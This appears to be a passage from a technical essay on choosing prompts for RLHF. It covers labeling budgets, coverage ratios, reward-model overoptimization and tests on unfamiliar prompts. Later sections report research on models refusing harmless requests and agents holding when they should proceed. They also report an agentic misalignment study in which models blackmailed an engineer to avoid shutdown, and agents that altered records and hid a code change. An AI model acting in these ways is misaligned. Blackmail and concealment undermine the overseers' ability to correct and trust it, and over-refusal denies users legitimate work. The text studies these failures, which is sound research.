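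A team choosing prompts for people to label should not copy this rule directly. When the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, it has made a mistake that human comparisons can correct. It would make sense to send some of the highest-scoring prompts to annotators, have them compare the policy's answer with the reference, and train the reward model on their comparisons.

### More prompts or more judgments per prompt

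A labeling budget can pay for more prompts, more answers to each prompt, or more people judging the same two answers. Suppose a team wants to estimate how often a new model beats an old one. Survey statistics gives the most efficient number of judgments per prompt:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_x}{c_j}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Here *c*_x is the cost of getting a prompt, and *c*_j is the cost of a judgment. The term σ_w² measures how much judgments vary on one prompt, and σ_b² measures how much the true chance of winning varies between prompts.

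The earlier figures were 15 minutes to write a prompt and 10 minutes to judge it. If annotators pick the generally preferred answer 84% of the time and each model has the better answer on half the prompts, σ_w² is 0.134 and σ_b² is 0.116. *m*\* is then about 1.3, so one judgment per prompt is close to ideal. Prompts from user traffic take no time to write, which strengthens the case for using as many prompts as possible.

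On prompts so hard that annotators are right only 60% of the time, the same formula gives six judgments. But a majority vote of five such annotators is right only 68% of the time, so a specialist who is right 85% of the time is worth paying up to five times as much as one of them.

If a team uses repeated judgments to filter out pairs that people disagree about, many of the pairs it drops are probably hard ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three most similar judgments, and dropped pairs on which these still differed widely. This raised agreement to 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. Some of that increase is automatic, because the filter removes pairs with low agreement.

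Most evidence on collecting more answers per prompt concerns test sets for reward models. With a fixed number of simulated comparisons, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more answers per prompt made a test set better at predicting results when the reward model picks the best of several answers. The benefit shrank quickly, and it wasn't significant for reinforcement learning.

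More prompts help only if the labels are sound. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

### What happens to ordinary requests

The main objection to using a pool of hard prompts is that most requests aren't hard. Even on the Arena, where visitors come to test models, more than 60% of prompts fall outside the hard category. Filtering for difficulty also changes the mix of subjects. Software makes up a much larger share of the Arena's hard prompts than of its expert ones, and mathematics is the second-largest subject among expert prompts but not overall. Setting a quota for each subject first, then choosing hard prompts within each subject, limits this effect.

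People also prefer different models on hard prompts. Using votes up to December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* rated Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 almost equally on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, they scored 1545 and 1440, a gap that implies Claude would win about 65% of the time. What experts liked about Claude's answers made little difference to the average visitor, so a reward model trained only on expert prompts may favor qualities that most users don't notice.

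Some evidence favors harder prompts. Li and colleagues ranked models using 250 high-scoring WildChat prompts and again using 250 random ones. The ranking from the hard prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from human votes on the Arena, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. A small random sample contains too many prompts that nearly every model answers well. But GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and prompts that rank models well don't necessarily make good training data.

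Results from training are mixed. In Shen and colleagues' test of prompt selection alone, the larger model gained 2.5 points in science and mathematics. It lost 0.4 in instruction following and 0.7 in understanding context, but neither loss was statistically significant. None of these studies ran the more direct test, which would have people label a hard pool of prompts and an ordinary one of the same size, then compare the resulting models on ordinary requests. Until one does, it is safer to keep some easy prompts, because a reward model can fail on kinds of prompts it has never seen.

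### A worked split

Suppose a team sorts prompts by how often its current model answers them well, which is about 95% of the time for easy prompts, 60% for medium and 20% for hard. If labelers compare two independent answers to a prompt, each good with probability *g*, the chance that exactly one is good is 2*g*(1 − *g*). This is highest when *g* is 50%, so medium prompts produce the largest share of pairs with a clear winner.

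LMArena's published votes include ties but not tie rates by difficulty, so this example assumes that annotators call a tie on half the pairs in which both answers are good or both are bad. When only one answer is good, it assumes they pick that answer 95%, 90% and 70% of the time.

| Difficulty | Prompts | Ties | One good answer, one bad | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 905 (45%) | 190 | 180 |
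| Medium | 5,000 | 1,300 (26%) | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 1,020 (34%) | 960 | 670 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,225 (32%) | 3,550 | 3,010 |

If the team's traffic were 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, a random sample would produce about 3,835 ties and only 2,060 correctly judged mixed pairs. The harder split gives nearly 50% more correctly judged mixed pairs for the same money. It also doubles the wrongly judged ones, from about 270 to 540, and more than half of those come from the hard prompts. Specialists should therefore judge the hard prompts first.

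The actual numbers of mixed pairs will be lower, because two answers from the same model tend to succeed or fail together, as Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2 showed. The team could measure its own rates by piloting a few hundred prompts from each group. It should decide beforehand how to handle ties. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in which annotators rated one answer better or significantly better, and discarded the rest.

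To estimate average user satisfaction, the team should weight the prompts to match its traffic, as with quotas. The weights here are 3 for easy prompts, 0.6 for medium ones and a third for hard ones. The team should also sort the pool by difficulty again after each round of training. If the next model gives good answers to 85% of the medium prompts and half of the hard ones, the share of mixed pairs (one good answer and one bad) falls from 48% to 26% for medium prompts and rises from 32% to 50% for hard ones.

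## How gaps in the prompt pool mislead the reward model

A reward model gives every answer a score, even when its training data contains nothing like the prompt. Suppose a team's comparisons include plenty of advice and fiction but almost no questions about tax forms. Training can then go wrong in four steps:

1. Tax questions have almost no weight in the reward model's loss, so training barely corrects its errors on them.
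2. The reward model scores tax answers using features that predicted annotators' choices on other prompts. If annotators usually preferred longer and friendlier advice, longer and friendlier tax answers score higher, even when their figures are wrong.
3. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a tax question, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. The policy's answers become less like those the annotators judged, so the scores become less reliable. They can keep rising while the answers get worse.

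Researchers call the last step overoptimization. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute it to changes in the policy's answers combined with uncertainty about what people prefer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage, and a standard result in their paper shows by how much. If *π*_ref(*y*|*x*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the reward model is

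$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a short, correct tax answer 90% of the time and a long, wrong one 10% of the time. The reward model can't check the figures and scores the long answer one point higher, which amounts to predicting a 73% chance that people would prefer it. With β at 0.5, the long answer's share rises from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 86%, so a moderately confident mistake by the reward model can change most of the policy's answers.

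Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this problem with answer length in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models. They trained the same policy with reward models of different sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores tended to rise because answers got longer, while answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Smaller reward models' scores also depended more on style than on overall quality. So the quality of a reward model's guesses depends on its size as well as its data.

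*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why such habits spread. It studies verifiers, which are programs or models that check answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Because every prompt updates the same model parameters, a wrong answer accepted on many prompts becomes more common, but if it is accepted on only a few, the updates from other prompts suppress it. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A reward model's bias toward long answers would probably spread the same way, because a policy can lengthen almost any answer. If a pool lacks harmless prompts that look harmful, over-refusal may spread.

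### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio measures the worst gap between the prompts people use and the prompts in the data:

$$C = \sup_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}.$$

Here *d*₁(*x*) is the frequency of prompt *x* in use, *d*₀(*x*) is its frequency in the data, and "sup" means the largest value over all prompts. If tax-form tasks are 5% of use and 0.1% of the data, their ratio is 50. The ratio for all other tasks together is 95% / 99.9%, or about 0.95, so the coverage ratio is 50.

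Liu and colleagues proved that their training method's performance guarantee extends to a new prompt distribution if this ratio, *C*, is finite. With *N* comparisons, the policy's average shortfall from the best possible policy is at most on the order of *C*/√*N*. A team with a ratio of 50 would therefore need 2,500 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as a team with a ratio of 1. If a task never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

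The proof depends on comparing the policy with one that is best on every prompt, so the shortfall *g*(*x*) on a prompt is never negative. The average shortfall in use then satisfies

$$\sum_x d_1(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x \frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\,d_0(x)\,g(x) \le C \sum_x d_0(x)\,g(x).$$

Suppose the policy is perfect except on tax forms, where its answers are one point worse than the best. If tax forms make up 0.1% of the training prompts but 5% of the prompts in use, its average shortfall is 0.001 points in training and 0.05 in use, which is 50 times as large. If the policy instead fell 0.001 points short on every prompt, its average shortfall would be the same in both.

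In the theorem, *d*₀ describes the prompts used to optimize the policy. A separate condition requires the comparisons to cover those prompts and the best policy's answers to them. A team can easily lower the coverage ratio by adding unlabeled tax prompts to reinforcement learning, but the gap then moves to the comparisons:

| Tax prompts in optimization | Tax prompts in comparisons | Use / optimization | Optimization / comparisons |
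|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1 | 50 |
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 1 |

The second row may be worse than the first because the guarantee depends on the square of the comparison coverage coefficient, and that coefficient can be as high as the ratio in the last column. In practice, this team would optimize the policy against the reward model's unreliable scores on tax prompts 50 times as often.

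### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.
- The true preference score lies within a fixed range and is one that the reward model could represent.
- The set of possible reward models has a property similar to convexity, which a large neural network need not have.
- Training finds the exact optimum of Liu and colleagues' own objective, which combines direct preference optimization with imitation of preferred answers.

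The imitation term helps when the data lacks comparisons for some of a prompt's possible answers. In one example, a prompt has three possible answers with true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data shows only that the first beat the second. Direct preference optimization lowers the second answer's probability to zero but has no data on the third, so it may give half the probability to the worst answer. With the imitation term added, the best answer gets all the probability.

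Even if the assumptions hold, the bound describes only the worst case, so it doesn't predict how a real reward model will behave. The full formula includes a factor of (1 + *e*^*R*)², where *R* is the top of the reward scale. Suppose *R* is 2, the comparisons cover the best answers perfectly, and the term for the reward model's complexity is 1, which is far too low for a neural network. With 10,000 comparisons, the bound is still at least 0.86 points. A coverage ratio of 50 raises it to 43 points, although the shortfall can never exceed 2. A real reward model might handle tax questions well by applying what it learned from other financial questions, or it might fail badly.

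The ratio is also hard to measure. Real users rarely type identical prompts, so a team has to group prompts into categories, and the ratio depends on the categories it chooses. If tax questions fall under "question answering" and that category has the same share in the pool as in use, the ratio is 1 even if the pool has too few tax questions. Liu and colleagues checked coverage by turning prompts into embeddings of 1,536 numbers and plotting the two directions in which the training prompts varied most. Prompts from two chat tests overlapped with the training prompts on this plot, but they could still differ in other directions.

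More recent theory still requires coverage. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, also find that error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, but they assume a linear reward model and a coverage condition. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, distinguish the error caused by sampling too few prompts and answers from the error caused by training the reward model on an older policy's answers. Unlabeled prompts can reduce the first error but not the second, which matters for budgets.

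### Testing reward models on unfamiliar prompts

Two early studies changed the prompts but kept the answers or the judges the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small open reward model on pairs of summaries. In one test they translated only the prompts into French, Spanish and German, and in another only the summaries.

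| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Changing the prompts lowered accuracy by only two points. The researchers also scrambled words in the prompts, and accuracy fell less than they expected, even with completely random prompts. This is a concern because a reward model that can pick the better summary without a readable source text must be relying largely on the summary itself, as it would if it were guessing from length or tone.

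Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared two kinds of reward. An explicit reward model is the separate model used in ordinary RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no such model, but the policy it produces still implies a reward:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

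An answer has a positive implied reward if training made it more likely, and a negative one if training made it less likely.

To change the domain of the prompts, Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles, which the same annotators had judged. The implied reward was less accurate than the explicit model on the news articles. In a broader test, they trained on one of three public preference datasets and tested on five others. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter model:

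| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Explicit | 75.3% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Implied by DPO | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Explicit | 70.8% | 64.1% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Implied by DPO | 70.8% | 59.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 77.5% | 65.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Implied by DPO | 74.8% | 62.0% |

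Explicit reward models lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. The answers and judges changed along with the prompts, so the prompts explain only part of the loss. Across all unfamiliar test settings, the implied reward was on average about 3 points less accurate than the explicit one, and at most 7 points less accurate.

The gap mattered more when Lin and colleagues used each reward to choose training answers for a new set of prompts. After two rounds, the policy trained with the explicit model won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, while the one trained with the implied reward won 11.1%. A team that trains with DPO should therefore consider training a separate reward model before using new prompts.

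These tests probably understate the problem. Both prompt-only tests stayed within summarization, so no kind of task was missing from the training data. They also measured accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. During training, a policy keeps producing new answers and learns from the ones the reward model overrates.

### Training policies on unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues found larger problems when training Nemotron-Cascade. They trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, mostly from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. When they optimized the policy on prompts unlike those in the pairs, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attributed to inaccurate reward scores. They reported this as an observation from development, not a controlled comparison.

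In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the language model's score on AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, by 2%. The reward model's data included mathematics, and the reward model picked the better answer on 98% of RewardBench's reasoning questions, but its scores were still less reliable than checking the final answer.

The final RLHF stage had no mathematics or code prompts, yet scores on mathematics and code tests improved, partly because the model repeated itself less and used its limited space better. Scores fell on IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as word limits. Wang and colleagues note that the RLHF prompts resembled IFEval's but that the reward model favored qualities people like over strict compliance. Even when prompts are familiar to a reward model, the comparisons may therefore teach it little about what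 matters in the answer.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested an extreme case by replacing the reward with random numbers between 0 and 1. Random rewards still change a model because it samples its most probable answers most often, so those answers collect the most reward. They compared a broad set of 10,000 mixed prompts with a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts, using the open model OLMo 3.

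With the broad set, scores on grade-school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed after about 400 steps. With the narrow set, the damage was mostly confined to the kind of prompt used in training. The mathematics score fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell only from about 65% to 62% and instruction following from about 79% to 77%.

The result was different for Qwen2.5-Math, which already had a strong bias toward mathematics. Random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts improved its mathematics scores, apparently by reinforcing correct answers it already gave often. With 10,000 general prompts from WildChat instead, its score barely rose on one mathematics test and fell on another.

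The two sets differed in size as well as breadth, so prompts in the narrow set were also repeated far more often. A learned reward model's errors are systematic rather than random, so a habit such as writing longer answers may spread to other tasks more easily than the damage in this experiment did. The study suggests that prompts with uninformative scores can do serious harm, and that the choice of training prompts partly determines which abilities suffer.

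### Training only on familiar prompts

To fix this, Wang and colleagues optimized the policy only on a subset of the prompts in the reward model's preference data. This needs no new labels, but a team that does it can't add unlabeled prompts to policy training the way OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF stage took about 800 steps of 128 prompts each, more than 100,000 in total, so it must have reused some prompts.

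This remedy also leaves the gap in place. If the comparisons contain no tax questions, the policy gets no direct training on such questions, though users still ask them. Both this remedy and ByteDance's selection of prompts with low reward scores prevent training from exploiting the reward model's errors, but neither improves the reward model.

Larger reward models and more careful training can reduce the need for the restriction. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, adding a safeguard against long answers and limiting extreme scores extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. However, the policy scored slightly lower on AIME25 after the longer run (51.2% against 52.6%), so stable training didn't guarantee better answers. The 72-billion-parameter reward model made these measures unnecessary, but running it on every answer takes much more compute.

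### Sending checkable tasks to verifiers

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade on mathematics, code and precise instructions in separate stages, using verifiers instead of the reward model wherever it could. This fixed the problem with precise instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 70.8% before reinforcement learning to 90.2% after the full sequence.

Checking answers can take a lot of compute, especially for code. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, each training step required 2,048 code runs, which took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores, or 46 core-hours. Each coding problem also needed good tests. Training on checkable instructions made ordinary chat worse, so NVIDIA moved that stage before RLHF, which could restore chat quality.

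Verifiers make mistakes too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgments. The two diverged during training, and the reward based on GPT-4o's judgments fell steeply near the end. Language-model verifiers accept correct answers in more formats than fixed rules do, but simple patterns in an answer can fool them. *Wrong the Same Way* recommends checking whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across many prompts, since training amplifies those most.

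A verifier also can't judge whether a tax explanation is clear. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) checks answers to questions that have known answers and uses a language model to compare answers to dialogue and writing prompts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combines a verifier with a reward model's scores. When training relied on the reward model alone for tasks that were hard to verify, rewards rose quickly and accuracy then collapsed. On a mixture of verifiable and open-ended tasks, the combination scored 64.1, slightly above the better of two language-model verifiers, which scored 63.3 and 59.0.

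Simple rules can fill some gaps with little effort. Nemotron-Cascade sometimes mixed other languages into answers to English prompts, so NVIDIA gave any such answer a score ten points below the lowest in its batch. A rule like this works only for failures the team has already noticed.

### Collecting comparisons where the reward model is weak

Of these remedies, only new comparisons teach the reward model what people want on the missing tasks. Suppose a pool of 10,000 labeled prompts contains ten about tax forms, and questions about tax forms make up 5% of use. Adding 91 more tax prompts raises their share of the pool to 1% and lowers the ratio of use to comparisons from 50 to 5. Lowering the ratio to 1 takes about 516 new prompts in total. With the writing and judging times assumed earlier (15 and 10 minutes) and three judgments per prompt, the first 91 would take about 68 hours and all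 516 about 387. Tax questions would probably need specialists, who cost more per hour.

Finding the reward model's weak spots may take a lot of work. LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar prompts from the reward model's scores alone. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar prompt, their detector ranked them correctly only 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar prompts, it also had to flag about 71.5% of the familiar ones. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 prompts were unfamiliar, a team would have to review about 7,270 prompts to find 475 of them. Comparing category shares in the pool with those in traffic is a better first step, though it misses gaps that the taxonomy's categories don't capture.

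In LeVine and colleagues' test, the reward model performed worse on unfamiliar answers than on unfamiliar prompts, which is another reason to collect the comparisons on the current policy's answers.

A team can also reweight the comparisons it already has, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained a reward model for the worst mix of prompts within a set distance of the original mix, by shifting weight in each batch toward the pairs with the highest loss. Allowing up to 20% of the weight to move raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Allowing 40% lowered the average to 61.0%.

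Raising tax questions from 0.1% to 5% of the data would move 4.9% of the weight, well within the setting that worked best. But all of that weight would go to the same ten prompts, which the reward model could memorize.

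## How prompt skew has shown in model behavior and how to check for it

Prompt skew is a mismatch between the prompts in a pool and the prompts a model receives in use. Its harm is easier to prove in theory than to detect in a real model, because a developer that changes its prompts usually also changes its answers, its annotators' instructions or its training method. The best-documented examples involve refusals of harmless requests, agents that behave worse than chatbots, and instructions in languages that the training data barely covered.

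### Refusing harmless requests

Some early Anthropic models recommended therapy to displeased users. They had trained on conversations in which crowdworkers either asked for help or attacked the model, and neither task required borderline prompts.

Bai and colleagues put more of the blame on having workers choose the more harmful answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy's scores on attack prompts climbed to the top of the range covered by the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests stayed well inside that range. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on an attack, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

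Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem, so the mix of prompts was probably one cause. The size of the reward model also mattered. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test for this behavior. It has 250 harmless questions of ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games and historical atrocities. The researchers made small edits to these to produce 200 contrasting harmful questions, for example by changing killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person. They read every answer themselves.

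| Model in 2023 | Refused outright | Refused in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words, which could happen if those words appear mostly in harmful requests in the prompt pool. But refusals also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its outright refusals by more than half without any change to the training data. Mistral's model had the opposite problem and, without a safety prompt, complied with even the most harmful questions.

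The overall rates also don't show which kinds of questions a model refuses. GPT-4 refused 16 of the 250 questions outright, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

Newer tests use harder prompts. *OR-Bench* (2024) defines over-refusal as declining a request when a safe and plausible answer is possible, such as when a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. It generated such prompts automatically. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran six recent models on this test and others in August 2026, and counted an answer as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labeled it a refusal.

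| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench's hard set, harmless | FalseReject, harmless | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

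Models that refused more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set also tended to refuse more of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A low refusal rate on harmless prompts may therefore mean that a model can tell them from harmful ones, or only that it seldom refuses anything.

Some refusals come from a safety classifier that is separate from the model. Anthropic's classifier blocked Opus 5 on another 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. These blocks made up about three quarters of its failures there, and adding borderline prompts to the preference data would not change them.

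The refusal rate on XSTest fell from 38% for Llama 2 to under 3% for every model in 2026, but borderline prompts may not be the cause. Over those three years, models also became more capable, developers changed their system prompts, and XSTest's questions were public the whole time. A team can measure the effect of its own borderline prompts by training twice, with and without them, and keeping everything else the same.

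A model that rarely refuses prompts on general tests can still refuse very often in one subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same biology prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts the researchers had written as legitimate research requests. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

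Agents can also over-refuse by stopping when they should act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) asks models whether an agent should proceed with an action or hold. The models chose to hold in 28.1% of the cases where the agent should have proceeded, and to proceed in 1.0% of the cases where it should have held.

### Safety training that didn't reach agent tasks

In other agent tests, models overstepped. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* study put models from several companies into fictional workplaces where they could reach a goal only by doing something harmful. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models, including Claude 4, chose to blackmail the engineer.

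Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools to call. They considered three explanations:

1. The safety training rewarded the wrong behavior by accident.
2. Training for other abilities, such as coding, had bad side effects.
3. The safety training had gaps, so in agent tasks the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about AI often end badly.

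They now think the third explanation is largely right. Further reinforcement learning on harmlessness improved behavior even in their baseline model, which is evidence against the first two. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the model had stopped acting as the character that safety training taught it.

One experiment added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the requests, yet scores on the agent tests improved faster. The effect was small but significant, and it is the most direct evidence that part of the gap came from the prompts.

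Filling the gap with matching prompts worked less well than one might expect. The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved properly. Training on them lowered the average rate of misbehavior on three agent tests only from 22% to 15%. Other training data did much better:

| Training data | Misbehavior in agent tests |
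|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, proper behavior | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model explaining its values | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because those chats contained no agent tasks; the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. When the team skipped the step that improved the prompts in these chats, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the step that improved the answers raised it to 19%. These experiments used demonstrations rather than comparisons, but they suggest that a team should check its answers before concluding that its prompts caused the problem.

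Kutasov and colleagues also got worse results when they used their reward model's scores to choose which answers to train on than when they used a language model as judge. They believe the reward model was poor at recognizing good behavior in agent settings. One would expect this failure from a reward model whose comparisons came mostly from chat.

A chat test can miss problems like these. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with a version of GPT-4.1 that misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave many when the system prompt presented a coding task.

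Other researchers doubt that better coverage would be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained models to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe behavior carried over to new tasks much less well. The paper's proposed explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so training on more examples from a limited set of tasks may not be enough.

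Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the text a model sees doesn't contain the limits of what the user has permitted. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmless if the user allowed it and harmful if not. If so, training a model to refuse bad requests is the wrong tool, whatever prompts are used in training. Their argument is strongest for permissions that nobody wrote down. It explains the blackmail less well, because the scenario's text contains everything a model needs to recognize that blackmail is wrong.

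There is also evidence that safety training can carry over to new tasks and persist through later training. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model with safety training on one type of agent task broke no limits in 48 attempts at that type. The researchers also compared it with a model trained only to complete tasks, using a type of task new to both. The safety-trained model broke limits for gain in 27.4% of 62 attempts, compared with 45.2% for the other model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that training to repair a misaligned model worked broadly, whichever task the researchers used. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness, which makes it less likely that later training had erased Claude's safety training.

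Anthropic changed its training, and every Claude model since Opus 4.5 has improved. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail-style tests. But according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), new tests found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more open to harmful misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found that agents failed in other ways, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

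Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model almost stopped blackmailing. But it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A team that adds a test's prompts to the pool needs a different test to check whether the gap has closed.

### Languages that were almost missing

InstructGPT did not fail in every language other than English, even though its training data was almost entirely English and a simple account of skew would predict that failure.

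OpenAI published two examples, which it had picked to illustrate this ability. Both used a prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Given the French prompt, the older GPT-3 replied with more French writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the Swedish prompt, GPT-3 continued with questions in Swedish, while InstructGPT wrote the story, but mostly in English.

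GPT-3 could already write both languages from pretraining. Training on English prompts seems to have taught it the more general skill of carrying out a request instead of continuing the text. The answer to the Swedish prompt suggests a limit to this generalization. The model understood the task and had the vocabulary, but it answered in English, the language of nearly all its training examples.

Two hand-picked prompts can't show how often either result occurred. OpenAI's unreliable language detector classified some of the prompts as French and some as Swedish, so the two languages may not have been entirely absent.

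In a similar quantitative test, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models trained on Python code, using prompts that contained almost no code. The larger models got better at writing Python functions and the smaller ones got worse. The researchers attribute the improvement to better general instruction following.

A gap in the prompts therefore seems to do the least harm when the model learned the skill in pretraining and only has to apply a general habit to it, and more harm when the right answer depends on judgments that the other prompts don't teach. That would fit Meta's experience with Llama 3, whose safety training in English didn't carry over easily to other languages. So a missing category is a reason to test the model there, but it doesn't prove that something is wrong.

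### A routine for checking

The following checks go from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Run one classifier over the comparison prompts, the reinforcement learning prompts and a recent sample of traffic.
2. Divide each category's share of traffic by its share of each pool. The largest result is the coverage ratio.
3. Have annotators compare the new model with a reference model on prompts from users whose data is not in training, and calculate a win rate for each category.
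4. Test refusals on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts about the same subject.
5. Try the same requests in chat, with tools available and under different system prompts.
6. Repeat the first two checks every month or so, and all of them for every new model.

The same classifier should label both pools, because two classifiers can disagree by more than the pools differ. If the classifier changes, the new one should label the old pool as well as the new traffic. Even a single classifier can mislead if it makes more mistakes on one source than on the other. For example, short replies in real conversations are harder to classify than complete requests from paid writers, so someone should read a few dozen prompts per category from each source.

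Suppose these checks give the following results for an imaginary product:

| Category | Share of traffic | Share of comparisons | Traffic / comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 35% | 45% | 0.8 | 61% |
| Questions | 40% | 38% | 1.1 | 61% |
| Code | 20% | 16.5% | 1.2 | 60% |
| Spreadsheets | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 45% |

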